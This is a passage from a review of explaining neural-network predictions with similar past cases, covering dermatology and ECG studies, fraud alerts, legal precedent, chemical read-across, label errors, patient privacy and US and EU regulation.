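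The review's strongest evidence for examples comes from Mertes and colleagues, who randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images or one of two kinds of attribution. Counterfactuals scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, even though the review counts them among its 861 clinicians. The study therefore measured lay people's opinions of altered images, and it does not show that doctors make better decisions when they are shown past cases.

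Only six of the studies explicitly examined overreliance by testing whether explanations made clinicians safer or more likely to accept errors. Two of the six reported a benefit, both by Cabitza and colleagues. One gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. The other was the "frictional" test with spinal X-rays. The review reports its gain in accuracy as significant, but it was not.

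A study by Gallée and colleagues found contrary evidence. Six readers saw prototypes together with scores for visual attributes, and became more confident in the model's predictions whether these were right or wrong. The review lists this study under prototype networks, which it classes as example-based, but cites the result in its section on attributions as evidence that attributions fail to prevent overreliance. If the result is treated as evidence about examples instead, the evidence on their safety consists of two favourable studies and one mixed one, with 32 clinicians in total.

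Another review found no consistent benefit from explanations as a whole. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Trust and related attitudes increased in four studies, decreased in three and did not change in three. A decrease can be desirable, as in two of the studies, where clinicians trusted the AI less when its wrong advice came with an explanation.

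### The missing comparison

None of these experiments showed clinicians the same predictions from a real network, once with attributions and once with the nearest past cases regardless of label, and measured how often their diagnoses were right. The ECG study came closest, but it changed the prediction rule along with the display and measured agreement instead of correct diagnoses. It also showed only the neighbours' true labels, so participants could not see how often the network had been right about those beats. Chen and colleagues showed a model's record on past cases, but the task was not diagnosis. A study of diabetes in pregnancy compared feature scores with examples, for both right and wrong predictions, but Brown and colleagues class its examples as counterfactuals.

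The skin clinic could fill this gap by expanding its planned test with 100 lesions to include a group that sees only the prediction and a heatmap. The test's ability to detect a difference in overreliance would depend mainly on the number of decisions about wrong predictions. If dermatologists accepted 73% of wrong predictions with heatmaps and 48% with past cases, the rates found in the ECG study, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 56 such decisions in each group, assuming the decisions were independent. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 60% against 50%, would require nearly 400 in each group.

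If each dermatologist reviews all 100 lesions, 15 of their decisions will involve wrong predictions, so collecting 400 such decisions per group would take about 27 dermatologists. The real number would be higher because decisions by the same person or about the same lesion are not independent.

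## How are past cases used in fraud detection, law and chemical safety?

Outside medicine, people also check predictions against past cases, but they often mean something different by "similar". A fraud analyst may want past payments that the model flagged for the same reasons, a lawyer wants precedents that support one side, and a toxicologist wants substances that act on the body in the same way.

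### Fraud alerts

When a bank's model flags a payment as suspicious, an analyst decides whether the alert is genuine. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy built a display of similar past transactions, coloured by whether they turned out to be fraud (*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, 2019). They had found in an earlier study that SHAP attributions alone did not help people make better decisions about alerts.

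Their preferred measure of similarity compares the model's explanations instead of the transactions. Suppose a model first checks whether a payment exceeds $10,000. It could then score payments of $9,990 and $10,010 for entirely different reasons, even if they were otherwise identical. The software computes SHAP values for every stored transaction and retrieves the transactions whose values are closest to the alert's. Transactions with nearly equal SHAP values also get nearly equal scores, so the share of frauds among the retrieved transactions shows how often the model was right when it gave a similar score for similar reasons.

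To test the display, Weerts and colleagues simulated an analyst whose confidence in an alert is the share of frauds among its neighbours, with closer neighbours counting for more:

$$c = \frac{\sum_j y_j / d_j}{\sum_j 1 / d_j}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance to neighbour *j*, and $y_j$ is 1 if that neighbour was fraud and 0 otherwise. If three neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2 and 4 and only the nearest was fraud, the confidence is 57%, compared with 33% if distance is ignored.

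They then checked whether this confidence ranked genuine alerts above false ones better than the model's own score. It was mostly better on three of four datasets, including real transactions from a major Dutch bank, and worse on the fourth. Searching by SHAP values worked best on all but one dataset. On the bank's data, the simulated analyst typically needed at least 20 neighbours to beat the model's score, so showing only the most similar case, as Nugent and Cunningham did, may not be enough. The models were random forests, not neural networks.

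Four real analysts at the bank, Rabobank, also tried the display. They rated its usefulness 5.64 out of 7 and its ease of use 5.96, but Weerts and colleagues did not measure whether it improved the analysts' decisions.

Later studies have not filled this gap. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) called for more research on how explanations can help investigators. Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran a more realistic experiment, in which professional analysts reviewed real transactions that the model had rated neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. None of the experiment's conditions included past cases. According to *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), the analysts saw 500 transactions with each of three attribution methods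 and 500 in each of two conditions without explanations.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) instead gives retrieved past cases to an AI agent, which uses them to investigate difficult alerts, along with links between transactions and explanations of the classifier's prediction. The study examines whether disagreement between the agent and the classifier can identify alerts that a person should review. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the agent has seen the classifier's reasons and may repeat them.

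### Do people find it fair?

In lending and criminal justice, both the past cases and the subject of the prediction are people. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a model that explains a loan decision with a short rule. The software finds past borrowers who satisfy the same rule, ranks them by how many features they share with the applicant, and shows the top five. In one example, the model had rated the applicant and all five borrowers as bad risks, but only four of the five borrowers turned out badly.

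Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested how people judge explanations based on similar past cases. In one scenario, an insurer's computer refuses a driver called Sarah the cheapest rate. The explanation describes Claire, a past customer with a similar driving record who had an accident the following year. Other explanations listed how much each input influenced the decision, described what Sarah would have to change to get the rate, or gave statistics for groups she belonged to.

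The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair 325 people found the decisions when each person saw only one kind or none. Another 65 people compared all four kinds for the same refusal. They rated the process as less fair when the explanation gave a similar case than when it described what would have to change for the person to be accepted. In interviews, one participant objected that a person who resembles someone who did badly may still do well. The decisions were fictional. The similar-case explanation gave only one past case, so participants could not see how often similar people had accidents.

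In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a simple classifier on data about criminal defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. The classifier was right about 67% of the time. For each defendant, the software looked for people in the training data with the same age group, race, type of charge, number of past convictions and juvenile record, and reported how many of them had the outcome the model predicted.

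The 160 online participants tended to find these explanations less fair than general descriptions of the model or of the data, but the differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.08). Some participants thought there were too few identical people, or too much variation in their outcomes, to justify the prediction. One complained that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 others, and that little more than half of them had reoffended.

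### Dodge's case against past cases

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, later argued that designers should generally avoid explaining predictions with past cases, unless the model itself works by comparing cases. One of his examples reads: "The training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended". Dodge makes four arguments:

- People seem to dislike these explanations. He also cites a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which examples persuaded people to follow wrong advice and did not improve their performance.
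- Distance is an unreliable guide to similarity. A small difference may change the prediction in one place and not in another, and the data leave out much that matters about a person.
- The evidence is too weak for the claim it has to support. In the 2019 experiment, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted outcome for 16% of the test cases. Dodge calls such explanations self-refuting.
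- The method needs access to the training data and permission to show it, which may conflict with privacy.

An explanation that undermines the prediction it is meant to support can still be a useful warning. If only six of ten people identical to Iliana reoffended, the prediction that she will reoffend has weak support, and a judge should know that. A list of the model's most important features would not reveal this weakness. The low fairness ratings may therefore be a sign that the explanations worked. Prakken and Ratsma suggest in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* that people may find case-based explanations less fair because they understand them better.

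The 2019 experiment gives this reply some support. Dodge and colleagues included defendants whose prediction would change if their race alone were different. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than others, and the gap was larger when explanations were specific to the defendant, as past cases were, rather than general. The evidence for past cases was again marginal, though (p = 0.07).

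This reply has three limits. The classifier did not compare Iliana with the ten people when it made its prediction, so telling her that it did would be false. Ten people are also a small sample. Even if 60% of people like Iliana reoffend, fewer than half of a random group of ten will do so about one time in six, so the ten cases may appear to contradict the prediction by chance. Finally, the ten are identical to her only in the five features that the software recorded.

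Some participants objected to judging a person by what others did. The same objection applies to the classifier, which learned from other people's records, though past cases make that reliance easier to see.

### When a precedent binds

Lawyers have a stricter test for using one case to decide another. Under the model of precedent that Prakken and Ratsma use, an earlier decision binds a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The new case must have every factor that favoured the earlier winner and no additional factor that favours the loser.

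Their main example concerns trade secrets. A company accuses a competitor of misusing its secret, and a court has already decided two similar disputes:

| Factor | Favours | Deception case | Bribery case | New case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor deceived the company | Company | Yes | No | No |
| Competitor bribed an employee | Company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company took security measures | Company | Yes | No | Yes |
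| Information was available elsewhere | Competitor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product could be reverse-engineered | Competitor | No | No | Yes |
| Company had told outsiders | Competitor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Winner** | | **Company** | **Competitor** | **?** |

If the new dispute had been the same as the deception case except that the information was not available elsewhere, the company would have had to win, because it would have had the same advantages and one fewer disadvantage.

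Neither precedent binds the actual new case. The company cannot rely fully on the deception case because the new case involved no deception and the product could be reverse-engineered. The competitor cannot rely fully on the bribery case because this time the company took security measures and the information was not available elsewhere.

Suppose a classifier predicts that the company will win. Prakken and Ratsma explain the prediction as a debate. One side cites the deception case, and the other points out the two differences. The first side replies that bribery is as dishonest a way to get a secret as deception, and that a product anyone can reverse-engineer is much like information available elsewhere. The deception case supports a win for the company if the user accepts both replies, and a user who rejects one knows which assumption to dispute.

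Prakken and Ratsma make clear that the debate does not show how the classifier reached its prediction. Their method uses only the training cases, which outcome each factor supports, and the prediction. It looks for a justification that would be acceptable in law, whatever happened inside the classifier.

### Why the nearest case may not bind

A search for the nearest case could have given a different answer. If every factor counts equally, the new case differs from the deception case on four factors and from the bribery case on three, so the nearest precedent is the bribery case, which the competitor won.

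A close precedent can also fail to bind when a more distant one does. Compare two other disputes with the deception case:

| New dispute | Factors that differ | Does the deception case bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts, but the product could be reverse-engineered | 1 | No |
| Same facts plus bribery, and no factors favouring the competitor | 3 | Yes |

The three differences all help the company, but the single difference in the other dispute hurts it. A distance measure counts differences regardless of which side they help. *Arguing With Cases* (1997) likewise argues that how a precedent can be used depends on the types of factor that differ, "rather than any notion of closeness".

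An older method, from *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* by Čyras, Satoh and Toni, also avoids distances. In the paper's example, a landlord named Bob wants to know whether £800 to £900 a month is reasonable for his small room with its own bathroom. One past case shows that small rooms rent for less, but a more specific one shows that a private bathroom makes up for the size. The method follows the more specific case and presents the two as an objection and a reply in its explanation.

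Precedents can conflict even under the strict test. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one earlier case requires a decision for the plaintiff and another for the defendant, and the facts alone cannot determine which to follow. As the title suggests, the paper's logic also includes time and jurisdiction, which an archive of facts and outcomes would leave out.

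Conflicts are common in ordinary data. Prakken and Ratsma tested their method on records of mushrooms, university applicants and customers of a telephone company. For about half of the 7,032 telephone customers, the records included someone whose features pointed at least as strongly to the same outcome but who had the opposite one. Binding precedents were therefore easy to find, even for wrong predictions:

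| Data | Correct predictions with a binding precedent | Wrong predictions with a binding precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers, all | 97% | 94% |
| Telephone customers, sample of 500 | 76% | 59% |
| University applicants | 95% | 69% |

In the full telephone data, a binding precedent is almost no evidence that the prediction is right. Prakken and Ratsma suggest also showing precedents with the opposite outcome. The choice of which precedent to show was fairly arbitrary, because there were often many equally good ones, about 77 on average in the full telephone data. Prakken and Ratsma did not test the explanations with users, and the classifiers that produced the predictions in the table were not neural networks.

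The method also requires specifying which outcome each feature favours. Prakken and Ratsma estimated this from correlations in the data, but these estimates can be wrong when features depend on one another. The method cannot represent features that have no single direction, such as blood pressure, where both high and low values can be signs of disease.

### Is the new chemical like the tested ones?

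Chemical regulators require evidence of similarity before they accept certain predictions. Testing a substance for toxicity is expensive and often uses animals, so companies can sometimes submit a model's prediction instead. These models, called QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships), predict a property of a substance from its chemical structure. A QSAR's applicability domain is the range of substances for which its developers consider its predictions reliable.

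In the European Union, Annex XI of the REACH regulation sets four conditions for using a QSAR prediction in place of a test. The model must be scientifically valid, the substance must fall within its applicability domain, the result must be adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risk, and the company must document the method. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also includes a defined applicability domain among its five principles for validating these models. Under the OECD's 2023 assessment framework, assessors also check how well the model performed on similar substances, which is much like checking whether the skin network was right about the nearest lesions.

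One common test of the domain uses leverage, which measures how far a substance lies from the average of the training set. For a model with a single input *x* and *n* training substances, it is

$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average input. A usual cutoff for such a model is 6/*n*. Suppose the input is a score for how readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water, the 30 training substances average 3, and the sum in the denominator is 30. The cutoff is 0.2. A substance with a score of 4 has a leverage of 0.07 and is inside the domain, while one with a score of 6 has a leverage of 0.33 and is outside.

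Read-across uses past cases more directly. A company predicts the toxicity of an untested substance from test results for similar ones, with or without a model. Annex XI allows this if structural similarity makes the substances' properties likely to be similar or to follow a regular pattern. The similarity may rest on a shared functional group, shared precursors or breakdown products, or a steady trend in potency across the substances. The company must also justify the comparison, because a similar structure alone is not enough.

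Chemicals with similar structures can differ in toxicity. Hexane, a common solvent, has a chain of six carbon atoms. Its closest structural neighbours are pentane, which has five, and heptane, which has seven. Long exposure to hexane can cause nerve damage, but neither neighbour is known for this. If nobody had tested hexane, a prediction based on these two neighbours would have missed the risk.

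The difference arises because the body converts hexane into 2,5-hexanedione, which damages nerves. Another solvent, 2-hexanone, looks less like hexane because it contains an oxygen atom, but the body converts it into the same compound and it causes the same damage. A toxicologist who compared breakdown products would choose 2-hexanone as the relevant past case. They could not use leverage to make this choice, because it measures only how unusual a substance's model inputs are.

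### What an embedding distance does not supply

In law and chemical safety, anyone who cites a past case has to say which differences remain and why they do not weaken the comparison. An embedding distance gives only the size of the difference. If a new lesion is 3 units from an archived melanoma, the dermatologist cannot tell from that number whether the new lesion looks more or less dangerous, or whether the difference matters medically. People also cannot dispute a single coordinate of an embedding the way a lawyer can dispute whether bribery is as bad as deception.

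The skin clinic could supply part of what is missing by storing named facts with each photograph, such as the patient's age and whether the lesion had grown. If the new lesion had grown and an otherwise similar archived melanoma had not, the difference would strengthen the evidence for melanoma. The sliders that Cai and colleagues built for pathologists are another partial solution, because they identify a direction in the embedding that corresponds to a medical concept. With either approach, doctors would still have to decide which concepts matter and whether each one counts for or against a diagnosis.

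## What does an archive of past cases need?

Even a perfect search for similar cases returns poor evidence if the stored diagnoses are wrong or if the archive contains few patients like the new one. A clinic has to know where the diagnoses came from, which patients the archive covers and how old the cases are. It also has to protect the privacy of the patients whose records it displays.

### Where labels come from

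Biopsy is the usual standard for diagnosing a skin lesion, but doctors don't biopsy every lesion. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes a public collection of 10,015 dermatoscopic images in which biopsies confirmed just over half of the lesions. The other labels rest on one of three kinds of evidence: no change in a mole over three visits or 18 months, a scan of the living skin at near-cellular resolution, or the same benign diagnosis made independently by two experts. All three apply only to benign lesions, so every melanoma label comes from a biopsy. The collection also leaves out lesions with ambiguous biopsy reports, so neighbours drawn from it probably agree on a diagnosis more often than lesions in an ordinary clinic would.

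Pathologists also disagree about biopsies. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight experts reviewed tissue from 792 suspicious lesions at eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions. The panel's diagnosis differed from the hospital's original one for 118 lesions (14.9%), and about half of these changes were from melanoma to something else or the reverse. If the panel was right, about 7% of the original labels were wrong about whether the lesion was melanoma, which is the question that matters most to the skin clinic.

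One hospital requires a second person to confirm every melanoma, and the panel disagreed with 5.7% of its diagnoses, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the five other hospitals with enough cases to compare. That hospital also used extra imaging and tissue stains, so the second reading may not explain the whole difference.

Software labelled the ChestX-ray14 images by searching radiologists' written reports. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, checked 50 images for each label. He accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding. The collection's creators had tested their software against written reports instead:

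| Label | Correct according to reports | Correct according to images |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% |
| Emphysema | – | 14% |

Emphysema is a lung disease, but most images with this label showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The software had apparently failed to distinguish the two terms.

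Having experts read the images avoids this problem but takes far more work. For VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection of 18,000 chest X-rays, three radiologists independently labelled each training image and five agreed on the labels for each test image, according to *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*.

### What a 10% error rate does to a vote

Suppose one label in ten is wrong, at random and equally often in both directions. A new lesion might lie in a region of the archive where every lesion is a melanoma, or in a mixed region where 80% are. The table shows how often a vote of ten neighbours would give each result:

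| Melanoma labels among ten | All melanomas, perfect labels | Mixed, perfect labels | All melanomas, 10% wrong | Mixed, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 11% | 35% | 5% |
| 9 | 0% | 27% | 39% | 17% |
| 8 or fewer | 0% | 62% | 26% | 78% |

If every label is correct, a single mole among the ten retrieved cases proves that the region is mixed. But if 10% of the labels are wrong, a single case labeled as a mole is about twice as likely in a region where every lesion is a melanoma as in a mixed one. Unanimous votes also become uncommon, even where all the true diagnoses agree.

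A clinic that knows its error rate can correct for it on average. If *p* is the true share of melanomas, the expected share of melanoma labels is

$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p$$

If 41 of 50 neighbours (82%) have the label "melanoma", the best estimate of the true share is therefore 90%. This correction doesn't work for label errors that follow a pattern. Of ten ChestX-ray14 images labelled "emphysema", only one or two on average show the disease, even though all ten labels agree.

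Wrong labels also distort the network's record on similar cases. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a network that classified every neighbour correctly would appear to be right only 90% of the time. In *Self-Supervised Radiograph Anatomical Region Classification*, Langer, Ritter and colleagues (2024) had a radiologist review the test images on which their network had apparently misidentified the body part. The label was wrong for 35% of these images, and another 11% did not belong in the dataset. Some disagreements between network and label have another cause, as with the ECG labels that relied on information the network never received.

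### Finding and repairing wrong labels

A case whose label conflicts with its neighbours' labels may be mislabelled, so the clinic can use the same search to check its archive. In *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020) train a preliminary network on the uncorrected data and use its class scores as embeddings. If a case's label differs from the majority label among its neighbours, the software removes the case or sends it to a person with a suggested correction.

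In tests on standard datasets with deliberately corrupted labels, the method matched or beat competing methods when the errors were random. On two sets of images, it did worse when the errors imitated confusion between similar classes. The paper's mathematical analysis also shows that the method needs the errors to be spread out, because mislabeled examples that lie close together can outvote correctly labeled ones.

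More seriously, automatic removal can delete correctly labelled cases. Suppose 45 moles and five melanomas look almost alike and all 50 labels are correct. The vote would flag the five melanomas. If the clinic deleted them, the next melanoma of this kind would have only moles as neighbours, and a wrong diagnosis of "mole" would have perfect support. It is safer for a pathologist to re-examine the tissue and change a label only if the tissue justifies it.

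SelfClean, another tool, uses a network trained without labels. It compares an image's distance from images with the same label to its distance from images with different labels (*Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, 2023). This is similar to the Trust Score, but uses the stored label instead of the prediction. In *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023), experts compared the 50 images that SelfClean ranked as most suspicious with 50 random ones. They found significantly more problems in the suspicious images in nine of 12 tests, which covered duplicates, irrelevant images and wrong labels.

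Detection of wrong labels was worse in a harder test. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) used 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, with labels taken from the captions of online atlases. Crowd workers with medical knowledge judged 32% of the labels clearly wrong. SelfClean was the best of the methods tested, but its AUC for detecting these labels was only 0.58. At most 35 of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious were wrong, hardly more than the 32 expected in a random sample. The crowd's judgments were themselves uncertain, since dermatologists agreed with them on only 67% of the labels they checked.

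SelfClean was much better at finding near-duplicates, such as two photographs of the same lesion. These affected 21% of the collection, and the 1,000 pairs SelfClean ranked highest were all genuine. Duplicates make a prediction look better supported than it is. If six of ten neighbours are photographs of one melanoma, the vote represents at most five patients, so the clinic should count each lesion only once.

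### Patients with few true neighbours

Support can be low because the archive has few cases of a disease, even when the diagnosis is not in doubt. Suppose an archive of 10,000 lesions contains ten examples of a rare tumour. Even if the network recognises the tumour perfectly, at most ten of a new patient's 50 nearest neighbours can have it, so support cannot exceed 20%. Yet finding all ten among the nearest 50 would be strong evidence for the diagnosis, because the tumour would be 200 times as common there as in the whole archive. A screen that showed "10 of 50 neighbours, 10 in the archive" would make this clear.

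Some diagnoses are missing altogether. HAM10000 contains no melanomas that lack pigment or grow under a nail, in the eye or on a mucous membrane. A patient with a melanoma under a toenail would have no true neighbour in that archive.

An archive can also be missing groups of patients. Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale to classify skin from type I, which burns most easily, to type VI, the darkest. Only 16 of the 792 lesions that Haggenmüller and colleagues collected came from patients recorded as having types IV to VI, and only two of those were melanomas. At that rate, a clinic would need about 20,000 suspicious lesions to collect 50 melanomas from such patients. It could borrow cases from hospitals with different patients, but differences between cameras might then affect which images count as similar. Until it has more cases, the clinic could show how many comparable patients the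 archive holds, so that a doctor can tell whether similar cases disagree or there are hardly any. This works only for groups that the clinic records.

### Keeping the archive up to date

A new camera can move every new lesion away from the old ones in the embedding. To check, the clinic could photograph some lesions with both cameras and compare the embeddings. If the two photos of each lesion are far apart, the old cases are poor neighbours for new patients even when their diagnoses are right.

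An archive that stores outcomes needs the date and treatment for each case, so that the search can exclude cases that predate a new treatment. If a drug halves the relapse rate, patients treated before it arrived will make a new patient's outlook seem worse than it is.

Changes in the definition of a disease are harder to deal with because the images stay the same. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study in which pathologists re-examined 20-year-old tissue without knowing the original diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions once called atypical moles. An archive that mixed the two periods would contain conflicting labels for the same appearance. Relabelling the old cases requires the original tissue or a scan of it, so it helps that the Vienna group behind HAM10000 scanned its available slides for later review.

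The clinic can add cases without retraining the network, as Schmaltz pointed out. It stores each case's embedding, prediction and, once it arrives, biopsy result. Typical distances to the nearest cases shrink as the archive grows, so the clinic has to recalculate any threshold or credibility score based on them. The added cases count as held-out cases until someone uses them for training.

Labelling is usually the slowest part of building an archive. *Accurate auto-labeling of chest X-ray images* describes software that labelled X-rays from three public collections using a similarity score, with seven radiologists checking a sample. Such software could fill an archive quickly, but if it labelled a case because the case resembled earlier ones, that label is not independent evidence when the case later appears as a neighbour. The clinic should mark such labels and leave them out of the count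 until a person has confirmed them.

### A displayed case is someone's record

Showing past cases means showing one patient's data to help treat another. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured what an outsider could learn from explanations that display the most influential training examples. They submitted each training case as if it were new and checked whether it appeared among the five examples in its own explanation. If it did, an outsider who submitted that case would know for certain that it was in the training set.

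This revealed 24% of the cases in a set of dog and fish images, 21% in a set of census records and 63% in a set of hospital records. Small groups were often more exposed. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital records, and the explanations revealed all of them. But there were exceptions. For example, only 1% of the young people in the census records were exposed. With a more elaborate attack, Shokri and colleagues recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 dog and fish images, but fewer than 5% of the records in the other two sets.

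A nearest-neighbour search over the whole archive is more revealing than the influence functions used in these experiments, because searching with a stored photograph returns that same photograph, at a distance of zero. Anyone with a patient's photograph and access to the tool could find out whether she was in the archive and, if so, read her biopsy result.

Some feature attributions leak information about training cases, even though they do not display other patients. Shokri and colleagues could often tell from gradient-based attributions whether a case had been in the training set, although their attacks on LIME did no better than guessing. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) investigates differential privacy as a defence. Differential privacy limits how much any one case can affect the trained network, but it would not protect a patient whose photograph the software retrieves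 and displays.

The simplest protection is to remove identifying details. HAM10000, for example, excludes images with tattoos, jewellery or clothing. A stronger method replaces the photograph with an artificial one. In *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021), Montenegro and colleagues require the artificial image to be intelligible, protect the patient's identity and preserve the evidence that made the case relevant. Only one of the earlier deep-learning methods they reviewed tried to preserve features relevant to the task. Later work, including *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement* (2023), tries to separate the features that identify a patient from those that show the disease, so that software can change only the identifying ones.

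Altered images are less faithful to the original cases. Nobody has biopsied the artificial lesion, so its label is valid only if the alteration left every relevant sign intact. A clinic could measure the loss by comparing the network's embeddings of the original and altered images, and by asking dermatologists to diagnose both versions without knowing which is which. Alternatively, it could show doctors only the number of neighbours with each diagnosis, which preserves the statistical evidence but prevents them from judging for themselves whether the cases are alike.

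### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29, explains the exemption's four conditions. One is that the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECG waveforms. The skin clinic's network analyses images, so it remains a device however well it displays past cases.

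A tool that compared symptoms and routine blood tests with those of past patients could qualify if it met the other conditions. For example, professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends describing the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies in plain language, with enough detail for doctors to judge whether the data represent their own patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. Tools for urgent decisions don't meet the condition of independent review, because doctors are unlikely to have time for it.

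These recommendations do not call for similar past cases. A list of such cases could help a doctor judge whether the data include patients like hers, but it would not by itself show what an ordinary network based its recommendation on.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight, and the people overseeing a system must be able to stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much. Neither article prescribes a type of explanation.

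Neither duty applies yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would normally apply to the skin clinic's network.

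Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says that the postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which do not include Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 still stands. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear how much practical effect the right will have before December 2027. A list of similar past borrowers would probably not be a sufficient explanation for a rejected borrower on its own, because it would not describe the system's role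 in the decision.
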